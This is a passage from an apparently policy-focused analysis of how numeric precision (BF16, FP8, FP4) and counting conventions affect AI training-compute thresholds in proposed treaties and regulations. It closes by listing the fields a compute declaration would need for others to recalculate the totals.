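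The last row comes from Mertens and colleagues, who studied models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In a separate analysis of difficult mathematics problems, the factor rose from 41 to 186. Both numbers are affected by noise in the benchmark scores and errors in the 6ND counts, so the true differences in efficiency are probably somewhat smaller.

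Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it. Both results can hold because the best model in the last period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one in the first, a difference large enough to outweigh nearly everything else. A twofold counting error is small by comparison. In their data, doubling a model's compute would raise a score of 50% to about 56%.

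Thresholds also become less accurate over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers' estimates of the rate differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between the study's first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, implies a factor of about six a year.

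Other estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons of individual models gave a median of about ten, but the results ranged from 2 to 400 and the researchers called the method quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, bases its estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on how quickly later models reach an existing level of capability with less compute. This estimate describes followers, who can learn from the leaders' models and methods, so it may not apply to the frontier.

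Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also explains why building any such figure into a counting rule would be unwise. Much of the apparent progress may come from better data, and some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one experiment, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so a correction fitted to small models could be badly wrong for large ones.

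The yearly rates can still be used to put the counting errors in proportion. This table shows how many months of progress would have the same effect as an error in the count:

| Yearly reduction in compute | 1.5-fold error | Twofold error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 2.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 60 times | 1.2 months | 2.0 months |

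If progress is sixfold a year, a regulator who ignores a 1.5-fold loss from FP4 makes about the same error as one who updates the threshold three months late. Numerical precision matters little for forecasts that compare models from different years or developers.

Numerical precision matters more when the other differences are small. A developer comparing two of its own runs, with the same data and architecture, can easily see the effect of a change in format. The counting rule alone may determine whether the law covers a model with a declared total just above a threshold. Precision also matters a great deal for limits on hardware, where a change from BF16 to FP4 can multiply the permitted operations by four or six.

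An international agreement could make precision more important by removing other sources of progress. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that training compute tracks capability reasonably well, especially when an agreement restricts research on algorithms. If those restrictions worked, better training methods would no longer make the threshold less accurate. But developers could still get more operations from the same chips by moving to FP4 with an existing recipe. Negotiators would have to decide whether to include such recipes in the list of permitted methods.

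### What proposed treaties assume about format

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development internationally. Four contain numerical limits, and the totals above which they would prohibit training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A factor of two from precision looks small beside that thousandfold range, but governments that agreed on a limit would still have to agree on what counts toward it.

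MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has the most careful definition. It would require monitoring above 10²² FLOP and prohibit training above 10²⁴. Parties would count either the operations performed in the format used or their FP16 equivalent, "whichever is higher". The draft doesn't explain how to calculate the equivalent. If the conversion is proportional to bit width, an FP8 operation equals half an FP16 operation, so parties would count the actual number of operations for any format of 16 bits or fewer. An FP32 operation would count as two.

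The rule therefore counts all operations equally, except that those in wide formats count for more. The hypothetical run would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16, FP8 or FP4, and as 2.4 × 10²⁵ in FP32. The higher FP32 count has little basis in capability, since FP32 training produces only marginally better models than 16-bit training, but it would affect few developers because FP32 is also slower.

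A less careful definition can cause serious problems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, another draft, defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations". Read literally, this leaves out the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit multiplications that make up half the work in modern training. Only the additions might count, because chips usually perform them in 32 bits. If the parties instead converted operations to 32-bit equivalents in proportion to their bit width, the hypothetical run would count as 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16 and 1.5 × 10²⁴ in FP4.

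Limits on speed have a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no numeric format for the thresholds at which two proposals would regulate clusters, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. At peak throughput, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 101 H100s in BF16, 51 H100s in FP8 or 10 GB200s in FP4. According to Ansari, a US executive order that the government revoked in January 2025 made cloud companies report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast network connections. That is about 101,000 H100s in BF16 but only 10,000 GB200s in FP4.

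A cap on a cluster's speed is supposed to make it impractical to secretly exceed the limit on total operations. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a cluster needs 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors measure its speed in BF16 but the operator trains in FP4 on GB200s at the same utilization, the time falls to 29 days.

MIRI's draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents and would require monitoring for any cluster with more than 16. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, or as a total processing performance of 15,824, the bit-weighted measure that US export controls use. For an H100 the definitions agree. For other chips they can differ, if the measure uses each chip's highest-scoring format, as the American rule requires:

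| Chip | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by bit-weighted performance |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Sixteen H100-equivalents would be 75 RTX 5090s under one definition and 37 under the other. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which 40 of these cards would reach. The memory limit would therefore remove most of the difference between the definitions in this case, but it won't for every chip, because memory per chip varies.

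MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the H100 as having 3–10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware. The H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090 in both BF16 and FP8. But the RTX 5090 also supports FP4, which the H100 does not, so the H100 is only 1.2 times as fast when each chip uses its fastest format.

The reasoning behind the limit of 16 also depends on a number format. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times assume FP8 at 50% utilization, although the unit is defined in FP16. In BF16 at the same utilization, the 10²⁴ run would take four years. On GB200s with an equal rating, running in FP4, it would take about one year. An FP4 run would probably have lower utilization, which would bring the time back towards two years, but the limit would then depend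 on the inefficiency of current software.

Assuming 50% utilization is reasonable for a small cluster. Luo and colleagues reached 57% of the RTX 5090's FP8 peak with 24 cards. At that speed, the cluster would take about three weeks to pass the draft's threshold for monitoring. Measured by 16-bit speed, it would count as only five H100-equivalents, so nobody would have to declare it. Their complete pretraining run used about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and cost less than $6,900.

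Satellites can detect a site's cooling equipment but cannot measure its H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can mostly detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these draw around ten megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. If newer chips perform more operations per watt, the largest site that can escape detection will hold more H100-equivalents each year.

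Some proposals would deal with numerical format more directly. Koopmanschap and Barten list restrictions on a chip's speed or precision among the mechanisms in two of the eight proposals. If a chip could train in only one format, inspectors would not have to find out which one the developer used. Such a restriction would need secure on-chip controls, which are not yet available.

### What a reader needs to convert a declared figure

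Without such controls, a declaration should give enough information for someone else to recalculate the compute under another convention. Casper and colleagues propose an itemized report that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. Four additional fields would account for most of the differences in precision and hardware.

The declaration should state the numeric format for each phase of training. One label for the whole run can be misleading because developers sometimes change formats partway through, as DeepSeek did with V4.

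It should also give the share of operations in each format. Luo and colleagues ran 72% of their operations in FP8, while the share is 91% in *LLMQ*'s example of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both are FP8 runs, but counting BF16 as 1, their bit weights are 0.64 and 0.55. Developers can report this in detail, as *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) does by listing the percentage of compute in FP4 for each component of three models trained on Huawei's chips.

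A compute declaration should list the chip type alongside the chip-hours, with a separate entry for each period in which the cluster had a different size. A reader can then look up the chips' peak throughput, estimate the cost, and tell whether a low number of hours reflects a small run or a fast chip.

Finally, the developer has to say which peak throughput it used to calculate utilization. Luo and colleagues report a utilization of about 73% for their first training phase, which ran at 238 trillion FLOP/s per chip. They divided by an effective peak of 327 trillion, which accounts for the mix of FP8 and BF16. The same speed is 57% of the FP8 peak and 114% of the BF16 peak. Hu divides by the BF16 peak even for FP4 runs, so the fastest FP4 run has a utilization of about 88%, although it reaches 22% of the FP4 peak. A reader who multiplied Hu's 88% by the FP4 peak would overestimate the operations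 fourfold.

How a convention counts attention can also change the total. Hu's formula does not halve the attention term, so with sequences of 8,192 tokens, its count for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 12% higher than the number of operations required.

Luo and colleagues published all four fields, so their run can serve as an example. In the first phase, 24 chips ran for 10.43 days at 238 trillion FLOP/s each. In the second, 96 chips ran for 7.16 days at 192 trillion FLOP/s each. The run used FP8 throughout, for 72% of the operations.

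| Convention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Sum of both phases | about 22,500 RTX 5090-hours |
| Equal count | Chip-seconds × speed, added over both phases | 1.65 × 10²² FLOP |
| Bit-weighted count | Equal count × (0.72 × 8/16 + 0.28) | 1.06 × 10²² |
| Capability-relevant compute | Equal count × 0.98 | 1.62 × 10²² |

The formula 6ND, with 2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, gives 1.68 × 10²² FLOP, within 2% of the equal count. This agreement confirms that the conversion works but, like any comparison based on a developer's own MFU, would not expose a false declaration.
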